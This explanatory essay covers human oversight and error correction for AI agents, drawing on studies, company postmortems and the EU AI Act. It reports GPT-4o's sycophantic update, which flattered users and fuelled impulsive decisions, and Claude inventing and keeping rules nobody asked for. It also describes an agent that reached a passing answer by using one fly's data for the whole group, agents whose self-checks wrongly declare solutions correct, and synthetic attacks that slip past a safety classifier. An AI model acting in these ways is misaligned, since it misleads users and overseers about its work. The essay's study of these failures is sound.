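Agents already check much of their own work, so the value of human correction depends on what the agents miss. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents that work by typing commands. For each run, language models identified when the agent first had a complete solution and what the agent then concluded from its own checks. The researchers rebuilt the agent's workspace as it was when the solution was first complete and ran the official test on it.

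The agents checked their solutions in 99.53% of runs. On average they detected 61.43% of the wrong solutions and repaired 49.36% of those they detected, so self-checking fixed roughly 30% of all wrong solutions. The best agent repaired 76% of the errors it detected, and the worst repaired 24%.

When an agent's checks reported an error, there was one 92.65% of the time, but when they found none, the solution was correct only 51.52% of the time. The second figure is low partly because only about three in ten of the first solutions were right, as implied by the published rates. If seven in ten had been right and the agents had checked them equally well, solutions that passed would have been correct about 85% of the time. Reviewers therefore have good reason to take an agent's report of an error seriously, but on tasks the agent usually gets wrong, passing the checks is weak evidence that a solution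 is correct.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CUADebug*, compared self-correction with human help on the same failures. They took 144 failed runs of Claude 4.5 Sonnet operating a desktop computer and restarted each one just before the mistake that caused the failure. The agent then continued with one of four kinds of information.

| What the agent received | Tasks completed, out of 144 |
|---|---|
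| Only the history of the run | 20 (13.9%) |
| Its own diagnosis | 22 (15.3%) |
| Another model's diagnosis | 41 (28.5%) |
| A person's diagnosis and correction | 46 (31.9%) |

The agent's own diagnosis hardly helped, while a person's more than doubled the number of tasks completed. Another model's diagnosis was nearly as useful as the person's, even though that model named exactly the same step as the human annotators only 29% of the time. In that condition, the run also restarted from the step the model had named. Perhaps an agent can recover from several points if it has a better idea of what went wrong. The four conditions also used different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the diagnosis's quality.

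Even with a person's diagnosis, the agent repaired its original mistake in only 75 runs. It completed 46 tasks, so at least 29 of the repaired runs must have failed for some other reason. The paper reports that 46 of the 75 repaired runs had a new critical error, which is also the number of completed tasks. These two counts match in nine of the ten conditions across its two experiments, so Zhang, Zhu and colleagues may have swapped the labels for runs with and without a new error.

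### Why going back doesn't undo an action

An agent's state includes its conversation so far, its plan and often the files in its workspace. Magentic-UI periodically saves its agents' state, and AgentGUI can restore both an agent's trace and its files. Restoring saved state doesn't reverse a payment or remove an email from someone's inbox. Someone has to ask for a refund or write to the recipient, who may already have acted on the email.

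Restoring the agent can make matters worse. If a user restores it to a point before it made a payment, its history no longer shows the payment, and it may pay again. The harness can guard against this by keeping a separate log of outside actions that restoring the agent doesn't erase, and by checking that log before repeating an action.

The restored state may also contain the bad plan that led to the mistake. Only 20 of the 144 desktop runs succeeded when the agent restarted with nothing but its history, which suggests that a fresh attempt achieves little by itself. The user may also not have gone back far enough. Wang and colleagues found that the false assumption behind a failure often came before the step that annotators had labelled as decisive.

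It is safer to stop an irreversible action before it happens. Magentic-UI's developers sort actions into three groups. The agent must always ask for approval before actions such as uploading a file and never needs to ask before actions such as scrolling. For actions that might be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask. Six of the 12 participants thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, and four wanted a third choice besides approving and refusing.

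### New instructions and old memories

Stored memory can carry a mistake from one run into many others. Magentic-UI can save a finished run as a plan and, if the user enables this, retrieve the plan for similar tasks. If the original run contained an error that no one noticed, later runs that use the plan could repeat the error until someone edits or deletes the plan.

Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), a press report from November, describes how Claude makes up extra rules during long tasks and keeps following them after they stop being useful. Until it fixes this in a future version, Anthropic recommends asking Claude to review its rules and drop the unnecessary ones. This corrects the problem for only one session, and the user first has to suspect that Claude is following a rule they never asked for.

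Adding an instruction is often the quickest way to change all later runs, but it can backfire. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), researchers told an agent not to ask unnecessary questions. In three repetitions of 200 scenarios each, a simulated overseer had to step in 80, 66 and 82 times with the instruction, and 67, 65 and 72 times without it. One of these differences is negligible, but there is no sign that the instruction helped. Adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran reduced total failures by 74% to 83%. Most users of commercial models can't do this because they lack access to the model's internals.

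### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Faults in the software that runs a model can look like faults in the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults that overlapped in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | New routing from 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
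| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code | Withdrawn on 2 September |
| A compiler bug, triggered by new code for choosing words | 25–26 August | The most probable next word sometimes disappeared | Code withdrawn for one model on 4 September and another on 12 September |

Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work across servers made the fault much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

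Anthropic's tests didn't pick up what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A rare fault is also hard to detect in noisy results. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, a test of 500 requests would include about four of them, even on the affected servers. Anthropic now plans to run its quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

The user reports were also hard to interpret. The three faults had different symptoms on different platforms. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their later requests were likely to go there too, while other users noticed nothing, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

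A repair exposed the compiler bug. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround after noticing that the most probable word sometimes disappeared. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding this second bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable words. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on unrelated conditions such as whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of speed. It also withdrew the new code from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had been unable to reproduce the bug there.

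### The same problem in 2026

Seven months later, in March and April 2026, Anthropic again had three overlapping problems that its tests had missed, this time in Claude Code (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*). On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning because long pauses made the program seem frozen. Its tests showed only slightly worse results, but users disliked the change, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April.

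On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it clear the reasoning on every later turn too, so Claude increasingly worked without a record of why it was doing things. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and trial use by staff. An unrelated change to the display suppressed the bug in most sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the public version. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

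The third problem was an instruction that limited the length of Claude's messages. Anthropic tested it for several weeks, saw no decline and released it on 16 April. It then ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the instructions to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

If the 3% drop were a fall in success from 80% to 77%, a tester would need about 1,500 independent runs of each version before the difference was twice its standard error, a common minimum for taking a difference seriously. Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce that number. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's main instructions.

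All of this comes from Anthropic's own accounts, and outsiders can't check how many of the complaints these faults explain.

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI had warnings before it released a faulty version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the update, which the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version was *sycophantic*, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

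Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But most of the standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company relied on the favourable results over the testers' impressions when it decided to release the model.

User ratings probably contributed to both the fault and the decision to release the model. OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Ratings can favour agreeable answers, so a trial that relies on users' approval may reward the same fault and isn't an independent check.

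By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced the problem. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised longer-term changes to training as well as to the system prompt. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, even when user trials look good.

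A later attempt to reduce flattery came with regressions. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the updated model made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures. Its score on OpenAI's test of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and on the harder version from 27.2 to 22.8. It still made fewer factual errors than the August model. The published results don't show whether the reduction in flattery, the shorter answers or something else in the update caused the decline.

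### How many clean runs are enough

One successful run after a correction is weak evidence that the correction worked, because the agent may often have succeeded before it too. If a failure occurred at random in 10% of runs and the correction did nothing, there would still be a 12% chance (0.9^20) of seeing no failures in 20 runs. It takes 29 runs without a failure to bring that chance below 5%.

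| How often the old version failed | Chance of 20 clean runs with no improvement | Clean runs needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 5 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

If whoever checks the runs notices only half of the failures, the 29 clean runs become 59.

Twenty-nine clean runs suggest the failure rate has fallen, but not that it is zero. If the correction had only halved the rate to 5%, there would be a 23% chance of 29 clean runs. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, the developer needs the 299 runs in the last row.

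These calculations assume that the developer knows how often the old version failed, which they can't learn from a single complaint. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* recommends running the agent repeatedly with and without the intervention and comparing the success rates. The test environment must resemble real use closely enough for the failure to appear. Anthropic's reasoning bug, for example, appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.

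### Tests built from past failures

A *regression test* checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. To build one from a failure, a developer saves the task and its starting conditions, writes down what must be true at the end, and runs the test whenever the system changes. For the renamed account, the test could require that the company directory is unchanged and that the message reached the real Alex Turner.

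These tests are harder to interpret for agents because their results vary from run to run. Suppose a developer has 200 tests, and each fails by chance 1% of the time. At least one will fail in 87% of runs of the full set, even if the latest change did no harm. Huo and colleagues point out that developers may be unable to tell whether such a failure comes from a defect, the randomness of the model or the environment. Developers need to repeat the failed tests before they blame the change, and they can't conclude much from a single pass either.

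Simulated tools and recorded responses can make the tests safer and more repeatable. But a corrected agent may take a new path and request something the recording doesn't contain. Huo and colleagues want better ways to replay traces and simulate tools, and note that no accepted measure shows when a set of tests for an agent is complete.

A regression test catches only the kinds of failure that someone has already seen and described. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters, which may catch another misconfiguration of the same kind but could not have caught the forgetful sessions of 2026. A test that checks only for a second "Alex Turner" would miss an agent that gave itself a different colleague's name. A test that requires the whole directory to stay unchanged would catch both cases, but it would miss an agent that deletes a chat channel.

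Since tests can't cover every failure, Anthropic now plans to gradually release changes that might reduce quality and to monitor them for longer before everyone gets them. Fewer people will encounter a new fault before the company can withdraw the change, but somebody still has to notice and report it.

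## How much reliability and oversight human review provides

The last premise in the usual case for a human in the loop is that people's help keeps its value as AI systems become faster and better. The share of errors that reviewers catch isn't enough to test this, because reviewers may also spoil good work, and some of the errors they catch stay uncorrected. The measures from the earlier steps have to be combined to estimate the net effect of review.

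### Failures left after review

Suppose a share *e* of a system's outputs are wrong, and a person reviews a randomly chosen share *s* of all outputs. The reviewer rejects a share *h* (the hit rate) of the wrong outputs they see and corrects a share *r* of those they reject. Review then corrects a share *s·h·r* of the wrong outputs, leaving a share *e*(1 − *s·h·r*) of all outputs wrong.

The reviewer also rejects a share *f* of the right outputs they see (the false alarm rate). Often this only wastes time, but a user may, for example, tell an agent to redo a correct calculation and get a wrong one back. If an unneeded intervention spoils a good output with probability *b*, review adds (1 − e)·s·f·b new failures. The total is

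failure rate after review = e(1 − s·h·r) + (1 − e)·s·f·b

The table shows results for 1,000 outputs from a mediocre system and 1,000 from a better one, all checked by a hypothetical reviewer (s = 1). The reviewer recognises 60% of errors and corrects half of those, but also rejects 5% of good outputs and spoils a fifth of those.

| | System that fails 5% of the time | System that fails 1% of the time |
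|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs before review | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong outputs recognised | 30 | 6 |
| Wrong outputs put right | 15 | 3 |
| Right outputs rejected | 47.5 | 49.5 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Failures after review | 44.5 (4.45%) | 16.9 (1.69%) |

The reviewer slightly improves the first system and makes the second one worse. Repairs and spoiled outputs cancel out at an error rate of e = f·b / (h·r + f·b), which is 0.01 / 0.31, or about 3.2%. This break-even rate does not depend on the share of outputs reviewed, so checking fewer outputs at random would reduce the harm to the better system but could not turn it into a benefit.

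Review also helps less when a system produces outputs faster than people can check them. If this reviewer can check 100 outputs a day and the system's daily output rises from 100 to 1,000, *s* falls to 0.1, and review lowers a 5% failure rate only to about 4.9%.

The break-even point depends heavily on *r* and *b*, which researchers seldom measure.

| Assumption changed | Break-even failure rate |
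|---|---|
| None | 3.2% |
| The reviewer puts right every error they recognise (r = 1) | 1.6% |
| Unneeded interventions spoil 1 in 50 good outputs instead of 1 in 5 (b = 0.02) | 0.3% |
| Unneeded interventions never spoil anything (b = 0) | None, because review can't add failures |

For a permission prompt, *r* is close to 1, since refusing a dangerous command stops it. It can be much lower for a research question, as when none of the three people who noticed that the aquarium price was a guess reached the right answer.

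People reject less when errors are rare, but the calculation also assumes that the reviewer behaves the same way with both systems. Suppose that with the better system this reviewer demands more evidence before rejecting anything, and the false alarm rate falls to 1%. If the reviewer's ability to tell right from wrong stays the same (a d′ of 1.9), the hit rate falls to 33%. The failure rate after review is then 1.03%, so review no longer does much harm, but it doesn't help either.

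### Choosing what to review

So far every failure has counted equally. If an original failure costs *L* and a spoiled output costs *M*, and the reviewer's time is free, review is worthwhile when

e·h·r·L > (1 − e)·f·b·M

For the system that fails 1% of the time, this holds when *L* is more than 3.3 times *M*. A reviewer who prevents three database deletions but spoils ten reports prevents more harm than they cause, even though the number of failures rises.

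Reversibility matters because it changes *r*. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks for approval after an irreversible action is only notifying the person. In that case *r* is zero. People can review reversible work afterwards, in batches.

Selecting cases that are more likely to be wrong also helps. Suppose a monitor picks out 100 of the better system's 1,000 outputs, including six of its ten failures, and nobody reviews the other four. The failure rate among the selected outputs is 6%, well above the break-even point. The reviewer repairs 1.8 failures on average and spoils 0.9 outputs, which leaves the system with a failure rate of 0.91% instead of 1.69%.

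Systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. Wang and colleagues cite a test of two systems whose accuracy without people differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends 500. It argues that beyond some point, sending more actions makes the system less safe because the reviewer gets tired and starts approving everything. That point depends on how quickly people tire. In the same paper, reviewers labeled 125 agent actions as risky or not and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people. Hit rates for risky actions therefore depend partly on whose labels researchers use.

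*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that people can't approve every action in a long chain. It recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and fewer approvals for agents that have proved reliable. Reducing approvals in this way makes sense for ordinary failures, but a good record is little evidence against rare and severe ones. An agent with 300 clean runs may still do something disastrous once in 1,000 runs.

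### What a second check adds

Many organisations have both an automatic check and a person. The value of the second check depends on how many of the first check's misses it catches:

combined hit rate = h₁ + (1 − h₁)·h₂

Here h₂ is the second check's hit rate on errors the first missed, which may be very different from its overall hit rate.

In Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts with 1,053 testers, a classifier blocked 937 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked 6 of the 116 it let through. Together they blocked 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

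The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier also caught, but only 5.2% of the 116 it missed, where their help would have mattered most. If the two checks had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116 instead of 6. They seem to have mostly caught commands that were obviously dangerous. A person who read each command carefully might catch many more of the ones the classifier misses.

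People can also improve the automatic check itself. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions and reported to Anthropic which ones got past the classifier. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The change also made it miss about 2% of the attacks in the final test set that it had caught before. The overall gain of five percentage points is much larger than the 0.6 that the testers' approvals added, although the two are hard to compare because the attacks were different from the commands in the testers' experiment. The improvement also applies to every later session.

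A human check adds independent information when the person has or gathers evidence that the AI lacks, as when a user checking the aquarium tickets knows that the family lives in Washington state. A reviewer who only reads the agent's summary and finds it sensible adds no independent information. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends working out in advance which party knows something the other doesn't, and when each should give a judgement before hearing the other's. It also suggests settling some disagreements with a physical experiment.

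Even people who run their own tests may get little new evidence. Wang and colleagues describe a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and confidently missed silent defects. They ran generic checks, which the defective code could pass, instead of designing tests for the specific defects that might be present.

### Experiments with people and AI together

The broadest evidence on whether people improve an AI's results comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that statistically combined 370 results from 106 experiments. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

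In the study's main comparison, people and AI working together did worse than whichever did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*, 95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). They did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues mistakenly cite the study as showing that teams perform worse than either people or AI alone. On average, an organisation whose staff did a task unaided would have gained from giving them the AI, but it might have gained more by leaving the task to the AI.

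Two things made a large difference.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19, not clearly different from zero |

In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, and people who saw the AI's answers were right 69% of the time. On photographs of birds, the corresponding figures were 81% and 90%. In terms of the formula, the AI's failure rate was 27%, and human involvement raised it to 31% for the reviews and lowered it to 10% for the birds. The break-even point therefore depends as much on the reviewer's knowledge of the subject as on the system.

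The main comparison is slightly unfair to the human-AI combinations. When people and the AI are about equally good, chance helps decide which scores higher, so picking the winner afterwards makes the score to beat a little too high. The harm also seems to have been smaller in later studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall harm or benefit in studies from 2022 and 2023.

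In over 95% of these systems, a person received the AI's answer and made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of the task from the start, too few to show whether that works better. People also rarely had a chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. People working with AI tended to outperform either one alone when they received both explanations and feedback on whether their answers were right. With explanations but no feedback, they tended to do worse than the better of the two working alone. The reanalysis compared separate studies, so other differences between them might explain this pattern.

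In *AutoAnalysis*, a later synthesis that covers generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone, and it falls to 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. Combinations did better when people and the AI handled different parts of the task. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, which they describe as a sanity check.

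Almost none of this research is about troubleshooting itself. Participants typically answered a series of questions with an AI's advice, and the scores measured task performance, with no extra weight for preventing a disaster.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of *high-risk* systems. These include systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. An agent that shops or writes code is normally outside this category unless someone uses it for a high-risk purpose. Four of the Act's articles cover most of the work of finding and correcting failures, and they divide it between the *provider*, who develops the system, and the *deployer*, who uses it professionally.

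| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 14, human oversight | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. |
| 26, deployers' duties | Deployer | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if it may present a serious risk. |
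| 72, monitoring after sale | Provider | Follow a plan to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. |
| 73, incident reports | Provider | Report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Investigate and correct the cause. |

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. In most cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each independently catches 60% of false matches, together they catch 84%. The checks need to be separate because a second person who knows that the first has approved the match may simply agree.

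Article 73 also requires a provider investigating an incident to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Otherwise, a company that quickly repairs a fault might destroy the only evidence of what happened.

No company has to meet the high-risk duties yet. They were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and the later one is for AI in products that already have EU safety rules.

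Article 14 describes what a reviewer must be able to do in more detail than many older rules, and under Article 26 a reviewer needs authority as well as access to the system's output. But neither article sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch or explains how to measure whether oversight is effective. A deployer could give a well-trained person full authority over a system and still not know whether that person catches 10% of its errors or 90%. Mitchell and colleagues criticise such frameworks for barely addressing whether people can realistically do what is expected of them at each decision.

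### How oversight rules can excuse a faulty system

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such policies can do harm. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

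His argument has two steps. First, most research shows that people can't reliably do what these policies expect, since they follow bad advice and often override good advice. Second, policies that assume people can do this make it easier to adopt a system that nobody should use. When critics say that an algorithm is biased or inaccurate, the agency replies that a person makes the final decision, which deflects the criticism without improving the algorithm.

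Green's main example is a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, when sentencing. The court knew of concerns about errors and bias, but allowed it as long as judges used their own discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have given the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score that may never change a sentence can't improve one, which leaves no reason to use it.

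He thinks better oversight wouldn't solve the whole problem. Even if a reviewer corrected every false match from a facial recognition system, people who object to police surveillance would still object, and the agency would find it easier to dismiss them.

The first step of the argument is too sweeping. Green himself mentions a child welfare agency whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and the 2024 meta-analysis found clear gains where people were better at the task than the AI. His evidence also predates language-model agents. The second step requires only that an agency can point to a reviewer without having to show how well that reviewer performs, so it doesn't depend on people always failing.

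Green doesn't want algorithms to decide without people. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would have to test how well they do so, first in experiments with lay people and then with the officials who would use it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan.

For agents, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes what such evidence could look like. It treats an agent whose reviewers approve everything as more autonomous than its official policy describes. A firm should record how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and should plant harmless but incorrect proposals to see whether reviewers notice. The planted errors would give the firm a value for *h*. For the rest of the formula, it would also need to check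 how often reviewers reject good proposals and what happens after each rejection.

### The nearest person takes the blame

Oversight rules also affect who is held responsible for a failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the person closest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the system and those who built it. Elish named this after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

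Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. After an automatic shutdown, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Later accounts described how the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and saved money on testing the valves.

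The operators made the accident worse, and Elish doesn't deny it. But she argues that blaming them draws attention away from the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

In a more recent example from Green, Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, but he blamed "sloppy" investigators, who later faced discipline.

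Permission prompts could easily have the same effect. Someone who approves hundreds of commands in a week is on record as approving each one. If one of those commands deletes a customer's data, the log contains that person's name but not how many harmless prompts came before it.

### Reasons to keep people involved

Some reasons for human oversight hold even if it doesn't lower the failure rate. A person who has been refused a benefit should be able to dispute the decision with someone who can change it. Twelve of the policies in Green's survey give people a right to ask a human to reconsider an automated decision. He notes that this puts the burden on those the system has already harmed, many of whom don't know that they can appeal or can't afford to. That is a reason to make appeals easier, and even an AI that seldom makes mistakes needs an appeals process.

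Organisations also need someone who is responsible for an agent's actions and can be made to explain them. Elish's argument suggests this should be whoever chose the system, set its permissions and decided how much time reviewers would have. That person will often be a manager or developer rather than the reviewer who clicked "approve".

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect user review to remain important even as models improve, because users know things that no one else does and their standards can shift as they watch an agent work. A better model may make fewer factual errors, but it can't look up preferences that users haven't formed yet.

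Government officials have discretion because rules can't foresee every case. Green would therefore leave a decision entirely to people if it requires a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, and mostly to the algorithm if it requires little judgement and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests.

These reasons require people to set goals, hear appeals and answer for the results, but not to approve every action. Those people need time and authority more than they need more approval prompts.

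### Scientists who check agents' methods

In their July 2026 report *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe what oversight demands of experts. They observed a computational biology laboratory that tests whether coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary research tasks acceptably. They divide the work of oversight into auditing finished runs, monitoring runs in progress and steering the agent beforehand.

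In the auditing example, the laboratory had filmed fruit flies while a small light went on and off. The agent had to compare the flies' speeds with the light on and off, averaging first for each fly and then across the group. Its results fell within the permitted range, and the team at first thought it had succeeded. When they checked its method, they found that it had used one fly's data for the entire group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average.

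Someone who checked only the answer would have missed this, because the answer was right. With a different set of flies, the same shortcut could have given a wrong answer. The scientists caught it because they knew how to do the calculation correctly and checked the steps.

The lead researcher used a simple plot for monitoring. The task was to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment of its walk. A walking fly alternates its left and right legs, so when one of the two lines on the plot rises, the other should fall. If they don't follow this pattern, something has gone wrong before the labelling starts. The researcher can check this quickly without relying on the agent's own account.

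Some errors don't show up in the plot. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The program still runs without an error message, and the lines still alternate. The team also didn't watch agents continuously, so this example shows what a useful warning sign looks like but not how well anyone would spot it during a live run.

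The steering example was a disagreement about how detailed the agent's instructions should be. With a short prompt, the agent had to work out more of the method and did slightly worse. A long prompt spelled out the steps and cost more to run. One scientist worried that it would "smuggle a solution" into the task, so that a success would mostly be the work of whoever wrote the prompt. Other users would face the same choice between leaving the agent to guess and doing much of the work they wanted to delegate.

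Passi and Singh conclude that a person can intervene usefully only if they know what the agent can do, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) concludes from 695 documented incidents that what users could know, see, stop and undo depended on the agent's setup as well as the model. All 12 kinds of failure in its classification occurred with both more and less autonomous agents, so lowering an agent's autonomy doesn't rule out any of them.

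Passi and Singh ask the companies that build agents to let users click on part of a result and see the steps that produced it. They also want clearer controls, with guidance on what each one does, and displays that match the user's task and expertise. The fieldwork didn't test these proposals. The first proposal resembles the interface in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study. People using that interface found errors faster but missed just as many.

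Their requests to organisations that use agents concern authority more than interfaces. They want these organisations to make access to logs and the right to an independent investigation conditions of buying an agent, and to make oversight part of someone's job, with time and training for it. They also want each organisation to decide in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials or demand a rerun. At OpenAI, the team that first saw the agents' message board in May 2026 could not have shut it down.
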